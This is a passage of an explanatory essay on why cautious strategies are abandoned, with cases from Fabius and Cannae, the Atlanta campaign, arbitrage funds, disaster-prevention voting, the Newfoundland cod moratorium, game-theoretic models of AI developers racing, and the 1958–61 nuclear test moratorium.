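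Fabius then had to go to Rome for religious ceremonies, and ordered Minucius not to fight while he was away. Minucius attacked anyway, while most of Hannibal's men were out foraging, and won a small success that was exaggerated in the retelling. The people voted him powers equal to the dictator's, which had never happened before. Minucius wanted the two men to take turns commanding the whole army, but Fabius insisted on splitting it so that his colleague could lose only half. Hannibal soon lured Minucius towards a hill with soldiers hidden in the hollows around it, and would have destroyed his force if Fabius had not come to the rescue. Minucius gave up his command and put himself back under Fabius. For once, the Romans had seen the danger of abandoning caution without suffering a disastrous defeat.

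The consuls who took over when Fabius's term ended kept to his methods, but for 216 BC the voters elected Lucius Aemilius Paullus and Gaius Terentius Varro, who had promised to beat Hannibal on the day he saw him. In Plutarch, Fabius urges Paullus to hold Varro back, because Hannibal will perish or leave Italy if nobody fights him that year. Paullus, whom the people had once fined, replies that for his own sake he would rather face the enemy's spears than the voters again.

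On 2 August 216 BC, at Cannae in south-eastern Italy, Hannibal surrounded a Roman army much larger than his own and killed most of it. Capua, the greatest city in Italy after Rome, and much of the south defected to him. The Romans now saw Fabius's caution, which they had called cowardice, as foresight. They elected him consul three more times, generally avoided large battles with Hannibal himself, and retook rebel cities when he was elsewhere. Hannibal stayed in Italy until 203 but never again came close to winning the war.

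### How far to trust the story

The historians who told this version had reasons to praise the dictator and blame Varro. Rome's first historian, Fabius Pictor, was a kinsman of the dictator, and later writers relied on him. Livy, who wrote two centuries after the war, despises Varro as a butcher's son who flattered the mob, and Plutarch portrays him in much the same way. Polybius, the earliest historian whose account survives, was a close friend of Paullus's grandson, and he too sides with Paullus against Varro.

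Even so, Polybius's account in *The Battle of Cannae, 216 BCE* makes it hard to blame Varro alone. Hannibal had captured the Roman army's grain depot at Cannae. The commanders wrote to Rome repeatedly for instructions, warning that he was plundering the country and that the allies were restless. The Senate decided to fight, raised eight legions for the first time in Roman history, and ordered the consuls to seek a decisive battle. Paullus quarrelled with Varro over the ground, which was flat and suited Hannibal's cavalry, but he too had come to fight, and he had told the troops that they had every advantage. After the defeat, the Senate publicly thanked Varro for not despairing of the city and gave him further commands, which suggests that it did not hold him solely responsible.

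The vote that promoted Minucius is the clearer case of people judging a strategy by its early drawbacks. The decision to fight at Cannae came partly from experienced senators who judged that caution was losing Rome its allies. They were wrong to fight the battle, but they may have been right about the allies. Hannibal's army was not visibly shrinking, either. Plutarch has Fabius say that less than a third of the original force remained, but Polybius gives Hannibal 50,000 men at Cannae, many of them Gauls who had joined him in Italy. The war ended because Scipio invaded Africa in 204, a plan that Fabius opposed. Fabius's strategy kept Rome from losing, but nobody can say whether it would have won the war by itself.

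### Johnston and Hood before Atlanta

Joseph Johnston, a Confederate general in the American Civil War, lost his command for much the same reasons, though he had a weaker defence. In May 1864 William Sherman advanced on Atlanta from the north with about 100,000 men. Johnston started with little more than half as many. He repeatedly dug in, waited for Sherman to move around his flank, and withdrew to the next strong position. On 27 June, at Kennesaw Mountain, Sherman attacked the trenches head-on and lost about 3,000 men to Johnston's 1,000. But by 9 July Johnston had retreated nearly 100 miles and crossed the last big river before the city. He had lost about 10,000 killed and wounded in ten weeks.

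Delay might have paid off. The North would elect a president on 8 November, and many voters were tired of the war. In late August even Abraham Lincoln expected to lose. If Atlanta had held out until the election, the Confederacy might have had a new government to negotiate with.

The Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, asked Johnston on 16 July what he intended to do. Johnston replied that his plan had to depend on the enemy's. Davis dismissed him the next day and promoted John Bell Hood, a corps commander who had been writing to Richmond to complain about the retreats. Hood attacked at Peachtree Creek on 20 July, east of Atlanta on 22 July and at Ezra Church on 28 July. He lost roughly 11,000 men in those nine days, while Sherman lost about 6,000. Hood then went on the defensive himself, and evacuated the city when Sherman cut its last railway. Sherman's troops marched in on 2 September,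 and Lincoln easily won re-election.

Johnston later claimed that he would have held Atlanta indefinitely. Historians of the campaign, including Albert Castel and Richard McMurry, have doubted this. He had given up nearly 100 miles in ten weeks and had only a few miles left, yet he would have had to hold the city for almost four months. Davis also knew that Johnston had fallen back to the edge of Richmond in 1862 and failed to relieve the besieged town of Vicksburg in 1863. When he asked Johnston for a plan and got none, he had good reason to think that the retreats would continue. His mistake was turning to Hood, whose attacks used up men the army could not replace and failed to save the city.

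### Clients who withdraw their money at the worst moment

Fund managers face a similar problem, and economists have modelled the damage that early judgement does. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, consider professionals who buy an asset after panicky traders have pushed its price below its true worth. The professionals know what the asset is worth, but the clients who supply the money do not, and can judge them only by results.

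In the paper's numerical example, the asset is worth 1, and everyone will know this by the third period. In the first period, other traders' pessimism alone would push the price down to 0.7. The funds have 0.2 to invest, and their buying raises the price to 0.9. Anyone who buys at 0.9 and holds until the third period will make 11%.

Then the pessimism deepens enough that the price would fall to 0.6 without the funds' support. The final value has not changed, so the opportunity has improved. But the funds have lost money, and their clients respond. The model represents the strength of that response with a number, a. If the funds lose 10%, the amount they manage shrinks by a × 10%. When a is 1, the clients withdraw nothing, and when a is above 1, they withdraw some of what remains. Withdrawals leave the funds with less money to buy the asset, which lowers the price further and leads to more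 withdrawals. The paper works through the case of a = 1.2, and the other rows below follow from the same equations. All the rows assume that the funds invested everything at the start, as they would if they thought a deeper panic unlikely.

| How clients respond to losses | Price in the second period | Money left in the funds | Gain available to anyone who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace whatever the funds lost (a = 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25% |
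| Neither add nor withdraw (a = 1) | 0.77 | 0.17 | 30% |
| Withdraw a little (a = 1.2) | 0.76 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Withdraw more (a = 2) | 0.72 | 0.12 | 39% |
| Withdraw everything (a = 3) | 0.60 | 0 | 67% |

In the last row, the clients leave just when waiting would earn them 67%, and the price is so low because they leave. Even at a = 1.2, the funds sell part of their holdings for well below what they paid.

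The clients in this model react sensibly to losses, because they can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck, a deeper panic or an incompetent manager. If they knew that every manager was equally good, a loss would be a reason to put more money in. The more managers differ in ability, the more sense it makes to treat a loss as a sign of a bad one.

Shleifer and Vishny also consider what might stop the withdrawals. Some hedge funds forbid clients to take money out for one to three years. Such terms were uncommon because a client who accepts them may be stuck with a bad manager. In the early 1990s American investors held about $20 billion of shares through closed-end funds, which don't have to return money on demand, and over $600 billion through ordinary mutual funds. Managers with a long record of success keep more of their clients after a loss. Those without one may sell early to avoid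 larger losses and a rush of withdrawals later, so the fear of dismissal alone can end a sound strategy. Limits on withdrawals do seem to help, since hedge funds with such limits in their contracts recover faster after a bad year.

Several well-known investors were judged before the results were in during the late 1990s, when they refused to buy technology shares they thought absurdly expensive. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management managed about $22 billion at its peak in 1998. Clients withdrew $7.7 billion over the next year and a half, and on 30 March 2000 Robertson announced that he was closing the funds. In London, Phillips & Drew had parted with its chief investment officer, Tony Dye, in early March. He had kept clients' money out of shares for years, and the firm had sunk to the bottom of the performance tables. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March and had lost more than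 three-quarters of its value by October 2002.

Robertson's clients had other reasons to doubt him, since Tiger had also lost heavily on the Japanese yen and on an airline. People also retell these two stories because the crash came so soon afterwards, while managers whose pessimism was simply wrong have mostly been forgotten.

### Voters who reward relief

Elections are the most important case. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured how American voters treat leaders who spend money to prevent a loss. They compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties with the vote for the president's party in five elections from 1988 to 2004. They measured each county against itself, so places that often flood did not distort the results.

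If a government raised disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, its party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote, yet each dollar reduced damage by about $7 over the next four years and by about $15 in the long run. These estimates are rough. Allowing for ordinary statistical error, the four-year figure could be anything from under $2 to about $13, and an additional project would probably save less than the average one. Over the period, federal preparedness spending fell from 28 cents to 5 cents for every dollar of relief.

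Although the paper's title attributes the problem to myopia, Healy and Malhotra tested several forms of short-sightedness and found little sign of them. Relief in the year before an election won no more votes than relief spread over three years. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the same president had started and finished them, so the problem was not simply that someone else would get the credit. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but they were as indifferent to relief spent on clearing debris or repairing public property as they were to levees. Hardly any preparedness money goes to individuals, so these data can't show whether voters would reward it if it did.

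One explanation is that people want prevention but don't notice it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked 2,932 Americans in 2021 whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating about three times as much as spending more on relief. Voters also approved nine of the eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022, a slightly higher rate than for measures from legislatures in general.

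These results are compatible with the election data. Survey respondents learned what each governor had spent, and a ballot paper describes the project. In an ordinary election, nobody gives voters this information, and news reports cover the flood and the relief cheques. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which would give them little reason to advertise prevention. But approving of prevention in a survey is easier than making sacrifices for it for years without seeing results, which none of these respondents was doing.

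### Impatience or distrust

Even voters who know about a plan may reject it because its benefits are far away. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews designed an experiment to find out why, described in *Does Timing Matter?* (2008). They gave 1,067 Americans a short briefing on Social Security, the public pension system. Participants read that if the government did nothing, the system would run short of money, taxes would rise and pensions would fall. A reform would immediately impose a smaller tax increase and a smaller pension cut, and save the proceeds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that put the shortfall 5, 10 or 40 years away.

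Support was moderately lower when the shortfall was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. The difference was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the difference associated with having a university degree. The whole effect came from people who did not trust the government to spend money wisely. Those who did were just as willing to pay for the distant benefit as for the near one. The published article, Jacobs and Matthews (2012), *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, added a second round of the survey and tested for impatience in several ways, including by checking whether delay put off older people more, since they might not live to see the benefits. It found little evidence of impatience. People doubted that the reform would work as planned and that later politicians would stick to it.

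The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on timing, because the researchers could randomly assign dates but could not randomly assign trust, and trusting people differ from others in many ways. The researchers tried to reduce uncertainty directly by telling some readers that experts thought the plan would work, but this barely changed how likely people thought it was to succeed. However, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) reports that calling the reform a "simple matter of bookkeeping" made the date matter less. Impatience is also hard to measure in a survey. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that the standard questions tend to mix up dislike of waiting with dislike of risk. Not every later experiment has found that trust matters in this way.

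If the finding is right, much of what looks like impatience is an expectation that politicians will abandon the strategy. The strategy described earlier loses 10 a year for five years and then gains 80. A perfectly patient citizen who is sure that the government will finish it values it at 30. If she instead sees a one-in-five chance, at the end of each of the first four years, that the government will drop it, the chance of receiving the 80 falls to about 41%. The expected gain is then just under 33 and the expected loss just under 34, so she opposes the plan. An impatient neighbour who is sure that the government will finish, but gives each year four-fifths of the weight of the year before, would reach exactly the same answer.

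But the same arguments will not persuade both of them. Telling the doubtful citizen how much the future matters won't persuade her, because she already agrees. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for long-term investments when the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. They were also more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, instead of Congress, would oversee the project.

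Steady doubt of this kind better explains why people refuse to start a cautious strategy than why they give up halfway. After three years, the citizen who sees a one-in-five chance of abandonment each year values carrying on at 46, because only one more opportunity to abandon the plan remains. She will turn against it only if her confidence falls over time. In Rome, confidence fell when Hannibal escaped from the valley and when he left the dictator's farms unburnt, though neither event was much evidence of whether the strategy was working.

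## Restraint whose costs fall on organised groups

The citizens in Jacobs and Matthews's surveys would all have paid something towards a safer pension system. Many cautious strategies spread the burden far less evenly. A fishing ban takes most of the income of thousands of families, who know they will lose it. The gains go to taxpayers and people who eat fish, who will hardly notice them, and to future fishers, who may still be at school. Even when the gains are much larger than the losses, the families who lose may have more influence over how long the ban lasts.

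### Why losers organise and winners stay at home

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why members of a large group may not join a campaign that would benefit them. If the campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore compares the time and money needed to take part with their own share of the gain, multiplied by the difference their effort makes. In a large group that share and that difference are both tiny, so a sensible member stays at home even if they want the campaign to win.

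The industry that pays 8 of the yearly 10 will receive only 5 of the final 80. After three years, it stands to lose 11 if the restraint runs its course, while everyone else stands to gain 71. If these are millions of dollars, and the industry has 10 firms and the rest of the country has 10 million people, each firm has $1.1 million at stake and each citizen has $7.10. A firm that could raise the chance of ending the restraint by 20 percentage points would gain $220,000 on average, so it would profit from spending $100,000 on lobbyists even if the other nine firms contributed nothing. A citizen's morning is probably worth more than $7.10, so spending it on a letter would be a loss even if the letter were certain to decide the matter. The same difference in individual stakes explains much business opposition to restraint, whether to fishing bans or to slowing AI.

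Large groups can still organise if the organisation also provides something that only its members get. FFAW-Unifor, the inshore fishers' union, represents more than 13,000 fishers and plant workers. It negotiates the price of their fish, and the same staff can lobby over quotas.

Olson's argument suggests that policies of this kind should rarely pass. The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to those that do. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes them as reforms made for the general public, without powerful backers and often against powerful opponents. A scandal or crisis may briefly produce enough votes to pass one. The public's attention then moves on, but the opponents still have their offices and their allies in the legislature. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik discussed how opponents can regroup when decisions move to other bodies or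 to later officials.

In 1988 the US Congress gave elderly Americans better protection against large medical bills and charged the better-off among them an extra premium. They protested that they had to pay immediately for benefits they would receive later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Congress repealed the law the following year.

Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that reforms last when they break up the old alliance of interests and give new ones a reason to defend the change. After Congress freed airlines from controls on fares and routes in 1978, new carriers entered and the old ones rebuilt their networks, and soon few airlines would have gained from a return to regulation. By contrast, when Congress replaced farm payments tied to crop prices in 1996 with fixed ones that would shrink over seven years, the farmers and their allies in Congress remained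 largely the same. They won emergency aid when prices fell in 1998, and a 2002 law brought price-linked subsidies back.

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, criticise analysts for rarely asking whether a policy will create its own supporters or undermine itself. A moratorium is unusually weak in this respect because the people who used to do the suspended activity still have their skills and often their equipment, and nobody can build a business on the moratorium's benefits until they arrive.

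### Saving for a successor with other priorities

Even a government that wants the gain may not want to leave it to its successor. Alesina and Tabellini (1990), in *A positive theory of fiscal deficits and government debt*, consider two parties that alternate in office and disagree about what public money should buy. If one party saves, the other may spend the savings on things the first party doesn't value, so the party in power borrows and spends on its own priorities. Debt ends up higher than a planner who took account of everyone would choose. It rises further if the parties are more divided or the government is less likely to win re-election.

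Fish left in the sea are a kind of saving too. Suppose a government can let its favoured inshore fleet catch 100 tonnes this year, or leave the fish to grow into 150 tonnes by next year, after an election. If it wins, it will give the fleet all 150 tonnes, but if it loses, the new government will decide the fleet's share. The table shows how many tonnes the fleet can expect, on average, if the government waits.

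| Chance of re-election | Successor gives the fleet nothing | Successor gives the fleet half | Successor gives the fleet everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 135 | 150 |
| 50% | 75 | 112.5 | 150 |
| 20% | 30 | 90 | 150 |

The government waits only where the figure is above 100. If it has an even chance of losing to a party that would give the fleet nothing, it opens the fishery now, although waiting would give the country 50% more fish. Impatience plays no part in this. If the parties agree about who should get the fish, as in the last column, elections make no difference. A legal guarantee of the fleet's share would have the same effect.

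The evidence from real governments supports this only in part. Pettersson found that right-wing Swedish local councils borrowed more when they were likely to lose office, but left-wing ones borrowed less. That better fits a rival model in which the parties disagree about how much to spend, and a thrifty government borrows to restrain a free-spending successor.

Party turnover also can't explain much about the end of the cod moratorium, because the Liberals had governed Canada since 2015, although six people held the fisheries post between early 2018 and March 2025, about as long as a cod takes to reach spawning age. But the fishing fleets had the same worry as the government in the example, because each could expect others to catch some of the fish it left alone.

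### How the cod closure lasted 32 years

Northern cod once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, with catches peaking at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock shrank in the 1970s, recovered somewhat in the 1980s and then collapsed. According to the government's current model, causes other than fishing killed more than nine in ten cod aged five or over each year at the worst point, between 1992 and 1994. Erin Carruthers, the union's fisheries scientist, disputed this account before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans in October 2024. She pointed out that the model treats every death as natural unless it was recorded as catch, so its natural deaths include fish that crews threw back dead.

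Carruthers also explained that the warning signs were easy to miss because cod gathered in fewer, denser groups as they became scarce, so trawlers that found a group still filled their nets. This effect, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability, is a reason to be wary when fishers report that the cod are back.

Before the closure the province had almost 24,000 registered fishers, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Evidence* (2024). The moratorium lasted sixteen times as long as planned, although Olson's theory would suggest that such heavy losses to so many people should have ended it quickly. One reason it lasted is that lobbying could not bring back the fish, and the spawning stock was still falling until 1995. Another is that the closure was never complete. The government allowed small inshore fisheries in most years, and from 2006 it ran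 them as a "stewardship fishery", in which fishers also collected data for its scientists.

Pressure for larger catches grew with the stock, which increased mainly between 2010 and 2016. Memorial University's chronology, *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*, records that in March 2017 government scientists wanted fishing kept to "the lowest possible levels". The union was already calling for much higher quotas, to help communities that were losing their shellfish return to cod. The government raised the quota that May, but cut it by a quarter in 2018 after an assessment showed the stock falling. In May 2023 an industry council asked for at least 17,000 tonnes, when the limit was just under 13,000.

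Five months later, government scientists adopted the new model that moved the stock out of the critical zone. The boundary of that zone is the limit reference point, the weight of spawning fish below which a stock's ability to reproduce is seriously impaired. Since 2010 the limit had been 851,000 tonnes, the average for the 1980s. The new limit was a little over 300,000 tonnes.

Officials gave the minister three options in May 2024. They recommended a 13,000-tonne stewardship fishery. The alternatives were a 15,000-tonne commercial fishery for inshore and Indigenous fishers only, and an 18,000-tonne commercial fishery that also admitted the offshore fleet. Citing court documents, SeafoodSource's *FFAW blames Canadian government for shortened cod season amid reopening dispute* reports that she chose the 18,000-tonne option with the support of the province's six Liberal MPs, who even suggested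 20,000 tonnes.

### The case for reopening and the objections

Adam Burns, a senior official, defended the decision to the committee as "cautious yet optimistic". He cited Canada's usual practice of fishing stocks in the cautious zone and the new model, which used data back to 1954. His colleague Bernard Vigneault said these data showed that cod could reproduce well at lower numbers than scientists had thought. The extra 5,000 tonnes lowered the chance of staying out of the critical zone by only about 1%. Offshore boats can fish in winter, when small boats cannot, so plants such as the one at Arnold's Cove could stay open all year without relying on imported frozen fish.

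Fishing communities also wanted more cod, but they disagreed about who should catch it. Dwan Street, then the union's president-elect, told the committee that union members had been "stewards of this resource for the last 32 years" and had landed most of their 2023 quota in four weeks. She thought they could catch much more without help from trawlers that target cod gathering to spawn. She wanted the government to keep an old promise to reserve the first 115,000 tonnes for inshore and Indigenous fishers. But in Labrador, some inshore fishers gained their own quota for the first time, according to their Liberal MP, Yvonne Jones.

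Jones also said that the union, the provincial government and the offshore industry had all pressed for at least 25,000 tonnes. A Conservative MP she listed with them protested that he had wanted a larger quota within the stewardship fishery, not a commercial reopening. VOCM reported that the provincial fisheries minister, Gerry Byrne, called the reopening "outrageous" and "ultimately political", though Jones said his government had written three letters asking for more fish. The main offshore lobby had also wanted a bigger catch, but Lapointe, in *Cod fishery revival offers a resurgence of hope*, accepted the decision on its behalf as a small, cautious step.

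George Rose, the fisheries scientist who said that the criteria had changed but the stock had not, told the committee why he doubted the new limit. If the stock had been able to reproduce normally since 2016, at least one or two years should have produced a historically average number of young fish, but none had. The stock had stopped growing, capelin were scarce and the government's own projections showed a decline. Oceana Canada (2024), a conservation charity, noted that with a catch of 18,000 tonnes the stock had about a 74% chance of declining and a 49% chance of being back in the critical zone by 2027. For a declining stock in the cautious zone, official policy allows a 5% to 25% risk of preventable decline.

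The 1% and the 49% are compatible because Burns was describing the risk added by the reopening, while Oceana Canada was describing the total risk. By Rose's account, the stock had a 42% chance of returning to the critical zone even with no fishing, and a 52% chance if the catch doubled. The government's argument is a good answer to whether 5,000 tonnes could ruin the stock, but government policy calls for more caution when a stock is already likely to shrink. Officials also admitted to the committee that they had no hard data on the economic benefits meant to justify the risk.

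### What later assessments show

The stock has grown since the reopening. The earlier forecast gave a 74% chance of decline, so this growth doesn't show that the forecast was bad. It also doesn't show that the reopening was justified. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that natural causes killed more than 20% of cod aged five or over in 2025, while fishing killed only about 4%. The stock therefore probably grew because of better conditions in the water, and would have grown slightly faster without the extra catch.

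The stock's "healthy" label is less certain than its growth. A stock counts as healthy once it reaches twice the limit, and the limit has fallen again, to about 238,000 tonnes. The present 542,000 tonnes would still be in the cautious zone under the limit that scientists adopted in 2023. It would be well inside the critical zone under the 2010 limit, though that comparison is rough because the newer model also estimates the stock differently. The assessors have also left out all tagging data since 2020 because they conflicted with the surveys and catch records, and the conflict has not yet been explained.

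It is too early to say whether the stock can support the larger catches now allowed, because cod that hatched in the summer of the reopening will not spawn until about 2031. The government more than doubled the quota to 38,000 tonnes in June 2025, arguing in *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador* (2025) that the stock was larger than the previous assessment had suggested. Reported catches that year were about 28,000 tonnes. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* puts total removals this year above 65,000 tonnes, including the quota of 59,000 tonnes and foreign and recreational fishing. Under the assessment's scenario closest to that total, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than now, compared with 21% if nobody fished, and a 5% chance of being in the critical zone.

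### What compensation achieved

In the earlier example, the industry needs a little over 11 to stop opposing the restraint. The government could pay it 6 a year for the remaining two years, or promise it 17 of the final 80 instead of 5. Either way, the industry receives an extra 12 and ends up 1 better off if the restraint continues. But regular payments maintain support only while they last, whereas a share of the final gain gives the industry a reason to protect the recovery, provided it trusts the promise. If the recovery runs late, the share alone is no longer enough, because each extra year costs the industry another 8. A long closure may therefore need both regular payments and a share of the final gain.

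When Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced the closure of the northern cod fishery in 1992, angry fishers tried to force their way into the room. Within weeks, the government raised the top weekly payment from $225 to $406 for people who agreed to retrain or leave the fishery. About 40,000 people qualified for the larger aid programme of 1994, far more than planned, and the money ran out in August 1998, nine months early. The government reopened the inshore fishery that same year. A single coincidence proves little, but the timing is what one would expect if the payments had been persuading fishers to tolerate the closure.

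After 1998, other things kept down the pressure to lift the moratorium. Crab and shrimp, which became plentiful after the cod collapsed, brought in more money than cod had. Many people also left, and the province's population fell by about a tenth within a decade of the closure. Compensation helped the moratorium survive its first six years but explains little of its survival over the next 26.

It also failed to create a group that wanted the recovery to finish and would have opposed larger catches whoever got them. The union asked for more fish in 2017, when the stock was still deep in the critical zone by the standards of the time. In 2024 it went to court over a plan that gave the inshore fleet about 84% of 18,000 tonnes. In June 2026 it welcomed a plan that gave the fleet 70% of 59,000 tonnes, a smaller share but nearly three times as much fish (FFAW-Unifor, 2026). The Nunatsiavut Government,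 which represents Labrador Inuit, objected to its own share. Conservation groups such as Oceana Canada and Oceans North (2026) were left to argue against the size of the total catch. The stock was officially healthy by then, so the union's welcome was reasonable, but the union had also asked for more fish before the stock reached that status.

The people with the most to gain from waiting could not take part. A 2019 Oceana Canada report estimated that a rebuilt fishery could support 26,000 jobs, 16 times the number at the time, if fishing stayed low and conditions were good. Most of the people who would hold those jobs were not yet fishing and could not know whether they ever would.

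Inshore fishers were promised the first 115,000 tonnes of cod, which might have given them a stronger reason to wait. But the minister let the trawlers in when the quota was less than a sixth of that. If a government again asks inshore fishers to leave cod in the water, they will have good reason to expect someone else to catch it.

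## Restraint that ends because a rival may not stop

Governments and companies face the same problem as Newfoundland's inshore fishers whenever a competitor can take the reward for their restraint or cause the danger they were trying to avoid.

Suppose a country expects to build a dangerous weapon in three years, and its only rival is two years behind. If the leading country stops work for five years while the rival carries on, the rival will have the weapon by the end of the pause. The pause will have delayed the danger by only two years, and the weapon's first owner may be less careful with it. A country acting alone can delay the danger by no more than the length of its lead, and it gives up the lead to do so. The AI company Anthropic has used a similar argument about its own promises to pause.

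The argument that a rival may not stop is hard to dismiss because it is consistent with everything advocates of caution believe about the danger. But the rival can make the same argument, and each side may be pressing ahead only because it expects the other to. Whether an agreement could stop both depends on what each would do if it were certain the other had stopped.

### When trust is enough and when it isn't

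*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize. Each can follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the winner's prize.

In a simplified version, two careful developers share the prize and earn 50 each over a given period. A developer who skips precautions works one and a half times as fast, so against a careful rival it would win the whole prize and earn 150 if nothing went wrong. If the chance of disaster is 50%, its average gain falls to 75. The first number in each cell below is the first developer's average gain, and the second is the rival's.

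| Chance of disaster 50% | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 75 |
| **First developer races** | 75, 0 | 37.5, 37.5 |

A developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 75 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 37.5 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 37.5, although both would have preferred the 50 from both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. A developer certain that its rival will be careful still gains 25 by racing, so trust doesn't solve the problem. For both to stay careful, they would need a penalty for racing or the prospect of later retaliation.

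If the chance of disaster rises to 70%, the incentives change.

| Chance of disaster 70% | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 45 |
| **First developer races** | 45, 0 | 22.5, 22.5 |

A developer now does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is being careful or racing. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but who may each run after a hare if they doubt the others. Trust is enough to keep both developers careful, but each must think its rival at least 82% likely to be careful. If the chance of disaster were 80%, that threshold would fall to 43%.

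One careful developer doesn't reduce the danger in either table, because the developer that races finishes first. If the chance of disaster is below a third, two developers who race earn more than two careful ones, so neither would want an agreement. Han and colleagues find that when the chance is between about 33% and 78%, developers who copy whoever is doing well mostly end up racing, even though they would all earn more by being careful.

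### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Public alarm grew after fallout from a huge American explosion in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. In a statement the United Nations published, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, acknowledged that stopping first might put his country at a disadvantage and complained that the Western powers were still testing.

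That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested again. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that the Soviet tests had continued into November. Soviet testing then stopped, although none of the three countries had signed an agreement.

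The negotiators soon disagreed about verification. Data from American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling small explosions from earthquakes. American scientists also calculated that a country could muffle a test by exploding the device in a large cavity. The United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union usually offered three. Burr and Montford note that the new American data were misleading, so the two sides spent years arguing over a problem smaller than it looked. The Soviet refusal to accept more inspections did not prove that the country intended to cheat. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

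The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* records a White House discussion in December 1959, three weeks before the American commitment not to test nuclear weapons expired. The director of the CIA said there was no evidence of Soviet testing. The attorney general still warned that history would judge them harshly if the Soviets had been testing while the United States held back. The president's science adviser reported that no weapon in development needed immediate tests. Vice President Nixon doubted that public opinion would let the president order tests within sixty days.

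On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing but promised to announce any tests in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). The Soviet government had already pledged in August not to resume unless the Western powers did (New Zealand Press Association, *Atom Tests*). From January 1960 the moratorium therefore had no end date, no inspectors and no agreed terms. It lasted another 20 months. The negotiators came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960, but in May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations soured.

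France had never joined the moratorium, and it exploded four bombs in the Algerian desert between February 1960 and April 1961. Soviet officials suspected that France's allies were learning from the results, which Britain and the United States denied. In May 1961 the Soviet delegate threatened to resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks*. France did not test again that summer, as an American delegate pointed out in a reply summarised in a chronology on the website of the human rights group ICAAD. So although the Soviet Union had a grievance over the French tests, its stated condition for resuming had not been met.

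On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev called his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that further tests were unnecessary and Khrushchev furiously told him to leave politics to others. The government announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. More than 40 tests followed in about two months, including the largest in history, at 50 megatons.

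President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, writing in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) that the United States had no other choice. Atmospheric tests took longer to prepare and began on 25 April 1962. In The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months, while a free country could not keep its best scientists waiting for a test that might never happen.

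### Rivalry and domestic pressure on each side

American leaders faced strong pressure at home to resume nuclear testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted tests, and one official estimated in 1959 that about 80% of the congressional committee on atomic energy did too. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, made the same demand on television that autumn, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. But Eisenhower and then Kennedy held out until the Soviet Union tested. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, which Khrushchev rejected. The timing and the offer both suggest that rivalry, more than domestic pressure, ended the restraint.

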